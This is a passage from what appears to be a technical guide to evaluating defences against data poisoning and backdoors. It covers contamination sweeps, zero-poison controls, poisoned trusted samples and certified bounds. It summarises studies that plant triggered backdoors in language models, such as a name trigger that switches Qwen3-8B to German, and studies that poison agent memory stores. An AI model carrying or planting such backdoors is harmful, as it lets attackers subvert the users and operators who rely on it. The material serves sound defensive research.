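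In the examples so far, extra clean data either weakened the attack or had almost no effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found attacks that mostly fail without extra clean data. They instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained neither German words nor the instruction. The copy still answered Michael's ordinary questions in English.

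Adding 100,000 lists that the model had produced for other users without the German instruction made the fine-tuned copy answer Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. The additional training steps don't explain this, because training on the poison alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%. A small classifier of handwritten digits behaved similarly. With 500 poisoned digits, the trigger worked on 9.8% of test images from classes the attacker had not poisoned, and adding 9,000 clean digits raised this to 60.5%.

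Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data provide a contrast. In the poison, Michael's name and the number task always occur together, so training can attach the German habit to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They express this in a simplified regression model, where the strength of the backdoor is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

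Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q ranges from 0 when the clean data is unrelated to the poisoned data to 1 when both cover the same task, and a and c are constants that reflect how strongly training resists each change. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. In the experiments, too, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero.

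The poisoned fraction predicted these results poorly. In another model, Gemma-3-4b, 1,500 poisoned lists in a dataset of 30,000 (5%) produced German in under 5% of answers to Michael, even at its peak during training. A single run with 2,500 in 100,000 (2.5%) reached 92%. The count alone wasn't enough either, because its effect depended on how much matching clean data came with it. The language models were small and the poison was unusual, so it is unclear how common the effect is. A tester should still record what kind of clean data the sweep adds.

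### Exposure in training and retrieval

A model updates its weights after each batch of examples, so how the poison is spread across batches can matter as much as the total amount. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists with several batch sizes. None of the nine runs with 16, 32 or 64 examples per batch produced any German. At 256 examples per batch, where the average batch held 1.27 poisoned lists, two of the three runs reached 24% German.

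Souly and colleagues found that when they packed poison densely, up to half of a batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, in which case a crowded batch wastes some of it. The number of examples needed also depends on the size of each update, so a threshold applies only to the training recipe used to measure it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

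For agents with a memory store, exposure is the share of poison among the entries they retrieve. Tan and colleagues instead chose ρ, the share of poison in the whole store, for MemAudit because it allows comparison between stores of different sizes, but the two shares can be very different.

Suppose a store has 990 genuine notes and 10 poisoned notes about refunds, so the poisoned fraction ρ is 0.01. When a customer asks about a refund, four of the five retrieved notes are poisoned, a retrieved share of 80%. For a question about delivery times, the share is zero. Adding 9,000 genuine notes on other subjects cuts ρ to 0.001 but may not change the refund answer, whereas adding 20 genuine notes about refunds barely changes ρ but could push most of the poisoned notes out of the top five.

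An average over queries can also hide how the poisoned notes are distributed. A mean retrieved share of 20% could mean that one note in five is poisoned for every query, or that all the notes are poisoned for a fifth of the queries and none for the rest. If a single poisoned note is enough to mislead the agent, the attack can succeed on every query in the first case but on only a fifth of them in the second. The tester should therefore also record the proportion of queries that retrieve at least one poisoned note.

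Two recent evaluations keep the necessary logs. *MemPoison* (2026) records which entries the memory accepted and which ones the agent retrieved. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) measures what fraction of the poisoned entries found by the search step pass a final check and enter an agent's prompt. It also reports the fraction of attempted poisonous writes that the store accepts. This second fraction matters for defences that block bad notes on arrival, because they lower ρ itself. For these defences, the horizontal axis should show the poison that the attacker tried to store.

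### Varying both counts

A tester can separate these explanations by varying the poisoned and clean counts independently. Suppose a first sweep with 2,000 clean items finds that a defence fails at 100 poisoned ones. The tester repeats it with 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 clean items of the same kind and looks for the number of poisoned items that causes failure each time:

| If failure depends on | 1,000 clean | 2,000 clean | 4,000 clean | 8,000 clean |
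|---|---|---|---|---|
| the poisoned count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| the poisoned fraction | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| contrast with clean data | more than 100 | 100 | fewer than 100 | fewer still |

If P is the number of poisoned items at failure and C the number of clean ones, the results may roughly follow P ∝ Cᵇ. A constant count gives b = 0, a constant fraction gives b = 1, and a negative b means that clean data is helping the attacker. Two thresholds are enough for a rough estimate,

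$$b=\frac{\log(P_2/P_1)}{\log(C_2/C_1)}.$$

If the defence failed at 100 poisoned items with 2,000 clean ones and at 160 with 8,000, b would be 0.34. Dilution would help, but quadrupling the clean data would raise the number of poisoned items needed by only 60%.

A tester who can't run the whole grid can learn a lot from three settings near the threshold, where ASR can still rise or fall. The first has 100 poisoned and 2,000 clean items, the second doubles both counts, and the third doubles only the clean count. If the poisoned count decides the outcome, doubling both raises ASR and doubling only the clean count leaves it unchanged. If the fraction decides, doubling both leaves ASR unchanged and doubling only the clean count lowers it. A rise when only the clean count doubles suggests contrast. Each setting needs several training seeds because results near a threshold vary from run to run.

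In training, exposure depends on whether the tester fixes the number of epochs or the number of steps. As the clean set grows, fixed epochs mean more steps, while fixed steps mean fewer passes over each poisoned item. Trying both at the largest clean count would show whether the choice matters. For a memory store, the tester can run the grid once with extra notes on the attacked subject and once with extra notes on other subjects. If only the notes on the attacked subject raise the threshold, the retrieved share is probably the better variable, and plotting ASR against it should put all the runs close to a single curve.

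The tester should run the grid both with and without the defence, because the defence can change b. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever at least 100 poisoned items reach the model, however much clean data there is, so b = 0. If an ideal filter deletes poisoned items before clean ones and always deletes 50 items, the attacker needs 150 poisoned items at every clean count, and b is still 0. If the filter instead deletes 5% of the dataset, the attacker needs 211 poisoned items with 2,000 clean items and 527 with 8,000, which gives b = 0.66.

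## The zero-contamination reference and the other controls

The first run of a sweep, at ρ = 0 with the defence on, is the zero-contamination reference. It measures how much the defence reduces performance when there is no poison, how often it removes or flags clean items, and how often the outcome that counts as a successful attack occurs through ordinary error. A tester who starts at ρ = 0.05 can't separate these from the effects of poison.

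### What a run without poison measures

Operators usually run a defence without knowing whether their data is poisoned, so its most common drawback may be the accuracy it loses when the data is clean. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports this loss for HARVEY, a defence that isolates suspicious training images. With no poison present, HARVEY lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.30 percentage points on five combinations of dataset and network.

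Other defences cost more. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, applied eight defences to CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with at most ten poisoned images out of 50,000. Plain fine-tuning cost 0.13 points of accuracy. I-BAU, which fine-tunes a model on images carrying a synthetic trigger, cost 5.70. On properly poisoned models, I-BAU cost only 3.85 points, and this is the kind of figure that benchmarks usually publish. If a model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected cost of using I-BAU is

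$$(1-p)\times 5.70+p\times 3.85,$$

which is 5.68 points when p is 1%. The cost also depends on the settings. Fine-pruning, which cuts out parts of the network and then retrains it, cost 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data for the repair and 0.28 points with all of it. The settings at ρ = 0 therefore have to be the ones used in the rest of the sweep.

For a filter, the tester should also record false removals as a share of the clean items,

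$$\text{false removal rate}=\frac{\text{clean items removed}}{\text{all clean items}}.$$

Many papers instead report the share of removed items that were clean. At ρ = 0 that share is 100% for any filter that removes anything, whether it removes ten items or ten thousand. Some filters also remove a fixed number of items. Meta-Sift, for example, ranks training images by how likely they are to be clean, and in *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) set it to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images every time. On a clean dataset, all 1,000 would be false removals.

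Some defences test a whole model instead of single items. Neural Cleanse searches a model for a hidden trigger and repairs the model only if it finds one. It raised a false alarm on 5 of the 11 nearly clean models that Xu and colleagues trained as controls for BadNets, an attack that stamps a small patch on images. Those five models lost an average of 2.71 points after the repair. The average loss across all eleven is about 1.2 points, which hides that six of them lost nothing.

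A run at ρ = 0 can also make a defence look better than it is. SAGE, the defence that Han and colleagues propose, compares each training image with a few that an expert has verified, by default 20 clean and 2 poisoned. It removes an image if the verified poisoned examples make up at least half of the total similarity weight. If the dataset contains no poison, the expert has no poisoned examples to supply, so every image scores zero and SAGE removes nothing. Measuring its false removals therefore requires a low but positive ρ, or ρ = 0 with a clean image that the expert has wrongly labelled as poisoned.

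To find how often the attack outcome happens by mistake, the tester measures ASR as usual. In image classification, this means putting the trigger on images from other classes and counting how many the model assigns to the attacker's target class. A clean model has never learned to associate the trigger with that class, but it still makes errors. With accuracy a, K classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, the mistake rate is roughly

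$$\frac{1-a}{K-1},$$

or 0.2% for a model that is 80% accurate on 100 classes. ASR at ρ = 0 is thus close to zero almost by construction. The same holds for the zero column of *MemAudit*'s question-answering sweep, where the attacker's answers were not even among the options. But if an attack counts as successful when an agent recommends one particular supplier out of four, an agent choosing at random would "succeed" 25% of the time with no poison at all.

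The tester should also check that the zero-contamination control contains no poisoned samples. BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite for backdoor attacks and defences, doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues left up to ten poisoned images in most of their controls. For the Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, those ten images raised ASR to between 11% and 16%, compared with 2–3% in models trained without the pattern.

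### Four cells and the differences between them

The zero-contamination reference is a baseline, but telling whether the defence or the poison caused a change takes four measurements: defence off and on, each with and without poison. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports all four on CIFAR-10 for MeCa, a defence that tries to identify the poisoned training images and train a new model on the rest. The results with poison are averages over eight attacks at 5% poison.

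| | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 87.86% accuracy, 0% ASR | 86.04% accuracy, 0.66% ASR |
| Poison | 85.81% accuracy, 74.45% ASR | 84.29% accuracy, 0.33% ASR |

Subtracting along the rows gives the effect of the defence, and subtracting down the columns gives the effect of the poison:

| Effect | Change in accuracy | Change in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, no poison present | −1.82 points | +0.66 points |
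| Defence, poison present | −1.52 points | −74.12 points |
| Poison, defence off | −2.05 points | +74.45 points |
| Poison, defence on | −1.75 points | −0.33 points |

With MeCa on, ASR was slightly lower with poison than without it. Pu and colleagues attribute the 0.66% ASR to ordinary misclassification. If they are right, the average ASR on poisoned data shows no sign of a surviving backdoor. MeCa reduced accuracy by 1.52 points with poison and by 1.82 points without it, which suggests that the loss has little to do with removing backdoors. The difference in differences, 1.52 − 1.82 = −0.30 points, estimates how much the presence of poison changes the accuracy loss from MeCa.

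These subtractions are less reliable when the runs are less closely matched. Without a defence, two of the eight poisoned models were about 92% accurate, roughly four points better than the clean model. Poison is unlikely to have caused the improvement, so the runs may have differed in some other way, or accuracy may vary a lot between runs.

Xu and colleagues traced a similar anomaly to undertrained models. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, usually falls gradually towards the end of training. For three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench, the first reduction is scheduled for epoch 100, but training stops then, so the models stay undertrained. Any defence that includes more training then tends to improve them, and this improvement appears in published tables as a benefit of the defence.

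To test the explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the learning-rate schedules of two attacks and ran three defences on nearly clean models. The defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under the schedule that BackdoorBench uses for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps images, and lowered it by 0.78 under the schedule normally used for BadNets. For the BadNets controls, the swap turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. These models had no working backdoor, so the gains can't have come from removing one. Among 48 papers proposing defences, Xu and colleagues found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on the undertrained models.

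Even with well-matched runs, the four cells don't isolate the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor. In Xu and colleagues' BadNets experiments, the poisoned models started 2.06 points below the clean ones. Averaged over seven defences, defending a model lowered accuracy by 2.34 points with poison and 1.98 without, a difference in differences of 0.36. After defence, the poisoned models were 2.42 points below the clean ones. Xu and colleagues report both the 0.36 and the 2.42. Which is closer to the loss from removing the backdoor depends on how much of the initial gap a defence would have closed anyway, and that can't be determined from these data.

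### The undefended curve

The tester can measure the two conditions without poison, with the defence on and off, once for the whole sweep, but has to measure the two poisoned conditions again at every ratio. The undefended curve plots the attack's success at each ratio with the defence off, so the tester can see whether there was an attack to stop.

*MemAudit*'s failures were hard to judge because it had no control without a defence. Such a control can also change which result looks better. In tests by Han and colleagues, the Feature Collision attack succeeded in 15% of trials after cleaning with Meta-Sift, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 25%. Without a defence the rates were 15% and 100%, so Meta-Sift had reduced only Bullseye Polytope's success rate.

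Attacks are most likely to be weak at the lowest poison levels in a sweep. When Xu and colleagues repeated their schedule experiment at 1% poison, most of the attacks failed to plant a backdoor, so they declared those runs void. In their main comparisons they also left out poisoned models with an undefended ASR below 90%. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring what it takes to remove a backdoor, but in a sweep it would remove the part of the curve where the attack is starting to work. It is better to plot every level with its undefended ASR, and to describe a level where the attack fails even without a defence as uninformative rather than as a pass.

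The tester should record undefended clean accuracy at each level as well, because heavy poisoning can lower accuracy without any help from the defence.

### What the literature reports

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at nine leading AI and security conferences. Most didn't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack. More have done so in recent years, although often vaguely. Many also didn't report how well the attack worked without a defence. Only about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences came with a clean accuracy figure.

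Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests with poisoning rates of 0, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. These are some of their results for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, averaged over several attacks and network types:

| Defence | Clean accuracy, ρ = 0 | Clean accuracy, ρ = 0.20 | ASR, ρ = 0 | ASR, ρ = 0.005 | ASR, ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 3.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.1% |
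| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 68.3% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.2% | 0.6% | 24.6% | 26.2% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 46.5% | 0.6% | 41.4% | 95.3% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 80.1% | 0.7% | 66.8% | 98.7% |

AIBD's low ASRs should not count as successes, because a classifier that hardly recognises anything can easily have a low ASR. With no poison, AIBD's clean accuracy is only 3.6%, compared with an average of about 80% for undefended clean models and 1% for random guessing. Its ASR is still the best of any defence at low ratios, at 0.0% with 0.5% poison and 0.1% with 1%.

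ASR at ρ = 0 does not show this. In the CIFAR-100 tests, every defence had an ASR between 0.0% and 0.8% at ρ = 0, about what ordinary errors would produce, while clean accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%. PDB and BadExpert had the same ASR at ρ = 0, and I-BAU's was nearly the same even though it lowered accuracy by about 40 points.

ABL treats the training examples a network learns fastest as poisoned and makes the network unlearn them. Its clean accuracy was 79.9% without poison, the same as the undefended average, so a tester looking only at ρ = 0 would conclude that ABL does not reduce accuracy. As the poisoning rate rose, accuracy fell to 70.0%, 64.0%, 53.1% and 17.9%. Undefended models averaged about 70% or more under each of the attacks, so ABL itself probably caused much of the decline.

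Abad and colleagues averaged those undefended figures over the poisoning rates, so it is difficult to say exactly how much. The averaging also hides how strong the attacks were at each rate. Blended's average ASR of 51% on one of their networks could mean that it worked about half the time at every rate, or hardly at all at 0.5% and nearly always at 20%.

Xu and colleagues got a very different result for ABL on nearly clean CIFAR-10 models, where it caused a loss of 33.2 points and ruined most of the models. The dataset and experimental set-up differed, and ABL may be sensitive to either, so a tester shouldn't take the zero-contamination reference from another paper.

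On ImageNet-1K, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, ASR was sometimes high even at ρ = 0, where poison could not have caused it. It was 50% after a defence called NAD and 62.5% after one called Reback. Clean accuracy was 0.1% in both cases, the same as random guessing. A model that gives every image the same class has an ASR of 100% if that class is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise, so a mixture of such models could produce these averages.

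Clean accuracy may not show how much data a filter has removed, so the results table needs a column for removals too. Against an attack called Gradient Matching, Han and colleagues got an ASR of 5% with both SAGE and an older filter called EPIC. SAGE removed an average of 897 of the 50,000 training images, including 480 of the 500 poisoned ones. EPIC removed 20,174, of which only about 60 were poisoned. SAGE's false removal rate works out at 0.8%, and EPIC's at about 41%.

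### Matched clean runs

When poison acts during training, the reference has to be a separate model trained from scratch without it. Halder and colleagues trained such references for language models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each clean model had the same architecture, number of training tokens and learning-rate schedule as the poisoned models it was compared with. They processed the clean text with the same program as the poisoned text, setting the amount of poison to zero, so that any quirk of the program would affect both.

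Halder and colleagues also compared the models at the same point in training. To see why, suppose a poisoned model has a perplexity of 21 on ordinary text and the clean model has a perplexity of 20 after the same number of steps. The poison has raised perplexity by 5%. If the tester instead used a later version of the clean model, with a perplexity of 19, the increase would appear to be 10.5%. That error could easily be larger than the effect of a small amount of poison.

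When the total number of tokens is fixed, poison replaces clean text. The 774-million-parameter model trained on 16.5 billion tokens, so 5% poison would leave it with about 0.8 billion fewer clean tokens than its reference. That loss probably has little effect. An additional clean run that stops 5% earlier, with its schedule shortened to match, would estimate the effect.

A similar control for an agent's memory is to add harmless notes equal in number and length to the poisoned ones. If the harmless notes lower the agent's accuracy as much as the poisoned ones do, the cause is the larger memory and not what the attacker wrote.

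The defended and undefended runs must also match in everything but the defence. In the Gradient Matching tests, Han and colleagues report 94.9% accuracy for the undefended model and 90.1% after Deep k-NN, a filter that removed only about 225 of the 50,000 images. Removing less than half a percent of the data is unlikely to lower accuracy by almost five points, and the other four defences in that test had similar accuracy, between 87.9% and 90.5%. Something else in the training may have differed. Running the whole defended procedure with the filter set to remove nothing would show whether it had. Removing the same number of images at random would then show how much of the remaining drop comes from having less data.

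Using the same random seed for the clean and poisoned models is sensible, but it doesn't make them near-copies. Xu and colleagues found that pairing models by seed did not narrow their confidence intervals, so the zero reference needs repeated runs like any other level. They also replaced the matched clean model with one trained independently with the same recipe. The average error was between 0.12 and 0.68 points for four defences, including fine-tuning and fine-pruning. For four others, including I-BAU and ABL, it was between 1.58 and 6.79 points, larger than many of the effects being measured.

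### When the defence's own trusted sample is poisoned

Many defences need a sample of data that the defender knows is clean. A filter may use it to learn what normal images look like, and a repair method may retrain the model on it. In most experiments the researcher sets aside some clean data, so the sample stays clean however high ρ goes. An operator who collected all their data from the web may have no such sample.

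Han and colleagues write that five representative defences of this kind collapse once less than 1% of the trusted sample is poisoned. They cite Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, whose abstract makes the same claim. The results behind it are more varied:

| Defence | Measure | Clean sample | Poisoned sample | Poisoned items in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 |
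| MNTD | Detection score (50% is chance) | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | ASR after repair | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU | ASR after repair | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 of 1,000 |
| MW-Net | Clean accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 of 100 |

Only I-BAU was tested below 1%. The frequency detector and MNTD, which looks for backdoored models, failed at 1%, and Neural Cleanse was tested at 3%. MW-Net, a training method for data with wrong labels, was tested at 20% and arguably didn't collapse, since its accuracy was still almost 12 points higher than with no defence. Zeng and colleagues give only one contaminated level for each defence, so their table doesn't show where any of them starts to fail. The table is still strong evidence that a small amount of poison in the trusted sample can matter a great deal, as a single poisoned image was enough to make the frequency detector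 fail.

They suggest that I-BAU and Neural Cleanse perform differently because I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images. Both defences retrain the model on trusted images to which the defender has added a trigger, so that the model stops associating the trigger with the attacker's class. When there are fewer of these images, a few that the attacker poisoned can more easily outweigh them and reinforce the association.

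Checking the sample by hand may leave poisoned images in it. Zeng and colleagues gave 48 professional data labellers sets of 1,000 images, of which 100 were poisoned. The labellers wrongly rejected 9.13% of the clean images. They missed 10.8% of the poisoned images when the attack had changed both the image and its label, but more than 86% when it had changed only the image. At these rates, about 1.3% of the images they accepted would be poisoned in the first case and 9.5% in the second. Both figures are above the 0.8% at which I-BAU failed, although that was on a different dataset.

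Automatic selection may do better. Zeng and colleagues report that Meta-Sift selected poison-free samples under a wide range of attacks. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compared defences given a clean sample, equal in size to 5% of the training set, with the same defences given images that an automatic method had separated from the full poisoned dataset. If an ASR of 20% or less counts as a success, the defences succeeded 23 times with the clean sample and 35 times with the selected images. The selected set was probably much larger, which may have made up for any poison left in it.

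A sweep of such a defence therefore has two contamination ratios, one for the training data and one for the trusted sample. Both should be zero at the zero reference. The tester can then raise ρ while keeping the sample clean, and afterwards fix ρ at a level the defence passed and add poison to the sample. A third series should select the sample from the contaminated data, as a real operator would. If 5% of the training data is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 items contains about 50 poisoned ones, which is more than Neural Cleanse and I-BAU had in their samples when they failed. A threshold measured with a guaranteed clean sample may be much too high for an operator who has to select the sample from contaminated data.

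## Choosing the attack used at each level

A sweep tries only some of the possible attacks, so apart from chance variation it can overestimate a breakdown point but not underestimate it. MemAudit's failure on question answering at ρ = 0.25 therefore puts its breakdown point at no more than 0.25 under the same criterion. Its pass at ρ = 0.20 sets no lower limit, because another attack might succeed at 0.20 or even at 0.02.

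### Filters that stopped only the weaker attacks

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They tested five filters on linear classifiers, one for spam emails and one for film reviews. Each filter discarded the 5% of each class that looked most unusual. The filters stopped all the existing attacks they tried, but those attacks were not designed to evade filtering.

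The new attacks took the defence into account and added poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data. Even with the filters in place, error rose from 3% to 24% on the spam task and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. The poisoned examples were coordinated, so each could look normal alongside the others. A filter designed for accidental errors, which usually occur independently, offers little protection against coordinated poison.

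One comparison changes only the attack. It tests a filter that discards examples the model fits badly, using a spam task with 3% poison. Error reached 10.0% under an older attack that ignored the filter and about 24% under a version that allowed for it. A tester who counted a 10-point rise in error as failure would have passed the filter against the first attack and failed it against the second.

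### Stealthy attacks on regression models

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested models that predict a number, such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan. They raised the level of poisoning from 0 to 45% in steps of 7.5 percentage points on four datasets, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. A stealth factor set the attacker's priorities, from caring only about damage at 1 to caring mostly about keeping the poisoned points close to the genuine ones at 0.1.

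They scored each defence by the share of the error that it removed,

$$\text{defence gain}=\frac{E_{\text{off}}-E_{\text{on}}}{E_{\text{off}}}\times 100\%,$$

where E is the test error with the defence off or on. A negative gain means that the operator would have done better without the defence.

The tests covered TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors; SEVER, which removes points with an unusual influence on the model; and Huber regression. Even against attacks designed only to do damage, some of these defences helped only at low levels of poison, for example below 15%, and did harm above that. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of them had a negative gain. In a separate example with artificial data, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at around 24% poison, even though it was given the number of poisoned points.

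With no defence, the stealthier attacks did less damage. A tester who picked the attack with the highest undefended error would therefore have chosen the one aimed purely at damage and missed many of the failures. The undefended curve shows whether an attack works at all, but choosing between working attacks requires results with the defence on.

A gain can be negative even when the filters removed the poison. The testers set the filters to reject 40% of the points at every level, so at low ratios the filters must have discarded many genuine points, which alone could raise the error. The gain at ρ = 0 would help to separate this effect from that of poison that got through.

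The attacker in these experiments knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The levels at which TRIM, SEVER and Huber regression failed are therefore upper limits, because an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence) might make them fail at lower levels. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose another defence, BayesClean, which rejects points that lie too far from the model's prediction, given how uncertain the model is. BayesClean did better than most of the others once poison exceeded 20–30%, but the study didn't include an attack designed against it, so it too might fail at lower levels than the results suggest.

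About 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed consider an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Yet they write in their introduction that defences are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers", which is hard to reconcile with 58%. The 58% may include papers that discuss such an attacker only briefly or test only a weak one.

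### Proofs that cover every attack

Testing more attacks can lower the upper bound on a defence's breakdown point, but a lower bound requires a proof. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives such a proof for the defence of the same name, which predicts by majority vote among models trained on separate parts of the data.

The proof depends on two details. The defender assigns each training image to a part by a fixed calculation on that image alone, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding an image can't move any other image to a different part. The defender also trains each model with a fixed image order and random seed, so the same part always produces the same model.

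An inserted image can therefore affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16:

| Images inserted | Worst possible vote | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34–16 | original class |
| 8 | 26–24 | original class |
| 9 | 25–25 | depends on the tie rule |
| 10 | 24–26 | may change |

Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tie to the class with the lower number. If that is the original winner, the prediction is safe against nine insertions, and otherwise against eight. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and its closest rival n₂, the number of insertions or removals that cannot change the prediction is

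$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 if it would go to the winner.

Altering an existing image counts as a removal plus an insertion. The altered image may be assigned to a different part from the original, so it can change two votes. The 34–16 result is therefore safe against only four altered images. But the proof holds whatever the poisoned images look like and however much the attacker knows.

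The guarantee also applies to a dataset that may already contain poison. An operator can train the 50 models on it and count the votes. If the lead is large enough to withstand eight changes and the attacker inserted no more than eight images, the clean dataset would have given the same answer. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

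To summarise a whole test set, Levine and Feizi count the test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and that the proof protects against m changes. The share of such images is the certified accuracy at m, and accuracy can't fall below it under any attack of that size. They then report the number of changes at which certified accuracy reaches 50%:

| Dataset | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
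|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |

With k models, the proof can cover at most k/2 changes, which favours a large k. But a larger k leaves less data for each model, and on CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy soon outweighs the benefit. Nine insertions in a dataset of 50,000 is a contamination ratio of 0.018%, far below the levels in most sweeps.

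The true breakdown point may be much higher than the calculated one. The calculation assumes the attacker can choose a different set of poisoned images for each test image, whereas a real attacker has to use one set for all of them. It also assumes that a single poisoned image is always enough to change a model's vote.

### Newer certificates

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one poisoned item changes a vote. In its setting, the attacker can change training labels but not the images. The paper calculates how many labels the attacker would have to change to turn each model's vote, then finds the combination of votes that changes the overall result with the fewest label changes.

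Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3. The older method certifies the prediction against one or two label changes, depending on how ties are broken. If flipping any one vote takes at least 20 label changes, the attacker needs at least 40 to force a tie, so the new method certifies the prediction against at least 39.

On CIFAR-10, their method certified a median of 219 label changes with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. Splitting the data into many parts can therefore weaken the guarantee when the models are already robust, although it had seemed necessary for a strong one. The guarantee also depends heavily on the choice of model. Levine and Feizi had certified 392 label changes on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models of another kind, using a version of their method for label changes only. The newer calculation for each model is exact only for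 infinitely wide neural networks. For real networks, it is an approximation that improves with width.

Researchers have also tried to certify ordinary training without a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how much poison can affect training, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for exact answers about unmodified training. Scale is the main difficulty for such methods. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method for neural networks is practical only with a few hundred training examples, and that a method based on bounding gradients can stop giving useful guarantees after a few training iterations.

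Some problems currently have almost no useful guarantee. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks that classify the points of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. When the attacker can change both labels and links, the smaller datasets are too sparse to split into more than about ten parts, so there is hardly any certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link.

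### Reporting both limits

A tester with a proof and a successful attack can put the breakdown point in an interval. Suppose an operator uses the 50-model CIFAR-10 defence and counts it as failed when accuracy falls below 50%. The proof covers nine insertions. In a sweep, the defence passes with 400 poisoned images and fails with 600:

| Result | Images added | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| No attack can make the defence fail | 9 | 0.018% |
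| No tested attack makes it fail | 400 | 0.79% |
| One tested attack makes it fail | 600 | 1.19% |

The breakdown point is between 10 and 600 images. The narrower range of 400 to 600 applies only to the tested attacks and should be reported that way. If a defence has no proof, as with MemAudit, the tester should say so and leave the lower limit at zero.

Both limits have to use the same criterion and the same kind of poisoning. A guarantee against nine insertions can't be compared directly with an attack that changes labels, because the original proof counts each changed label as two changes. For a backdoor, the tester can count the votes on test images that carry the trigger. ASR then can't exceed the share of those images for which the proof doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

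Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, calculate lower and upper limits on how many training labels an attacker must change to get one chosen test case misclassified. They prove that, even for linear classifiers, deciding whether fewer than a given number of changes would suffice is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. They therefore split the data into small pieces, solve each exactly and add up the answers to get a lower limit. For the upper limit, they look for a classifier that misclassifies the test case as the attacker wants and count the training labels that disagree with it.

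On a census dataset with 80,136 training examples, the average lower limit was 87 changes (0.11% of the data) and the average upper limit was 2,542 (3.2%). But the lower limit was zero for about 85% of the test cases, and much of the average comes from a small group with limits above 500. A tester should report the distribution of the limits as well as their mean.

The upper limit shows only that some linear classifier fits the altered labels and gives the attacker's answer. The victim's training may produce a different classifier. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels and retrained on the census data, they got the attacker's answer only about a third of the time. Finding an upper limit on the breakdown point of a particular training procedure requires running that procedure, as a sweep does.

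### Choosing a small set of attacks

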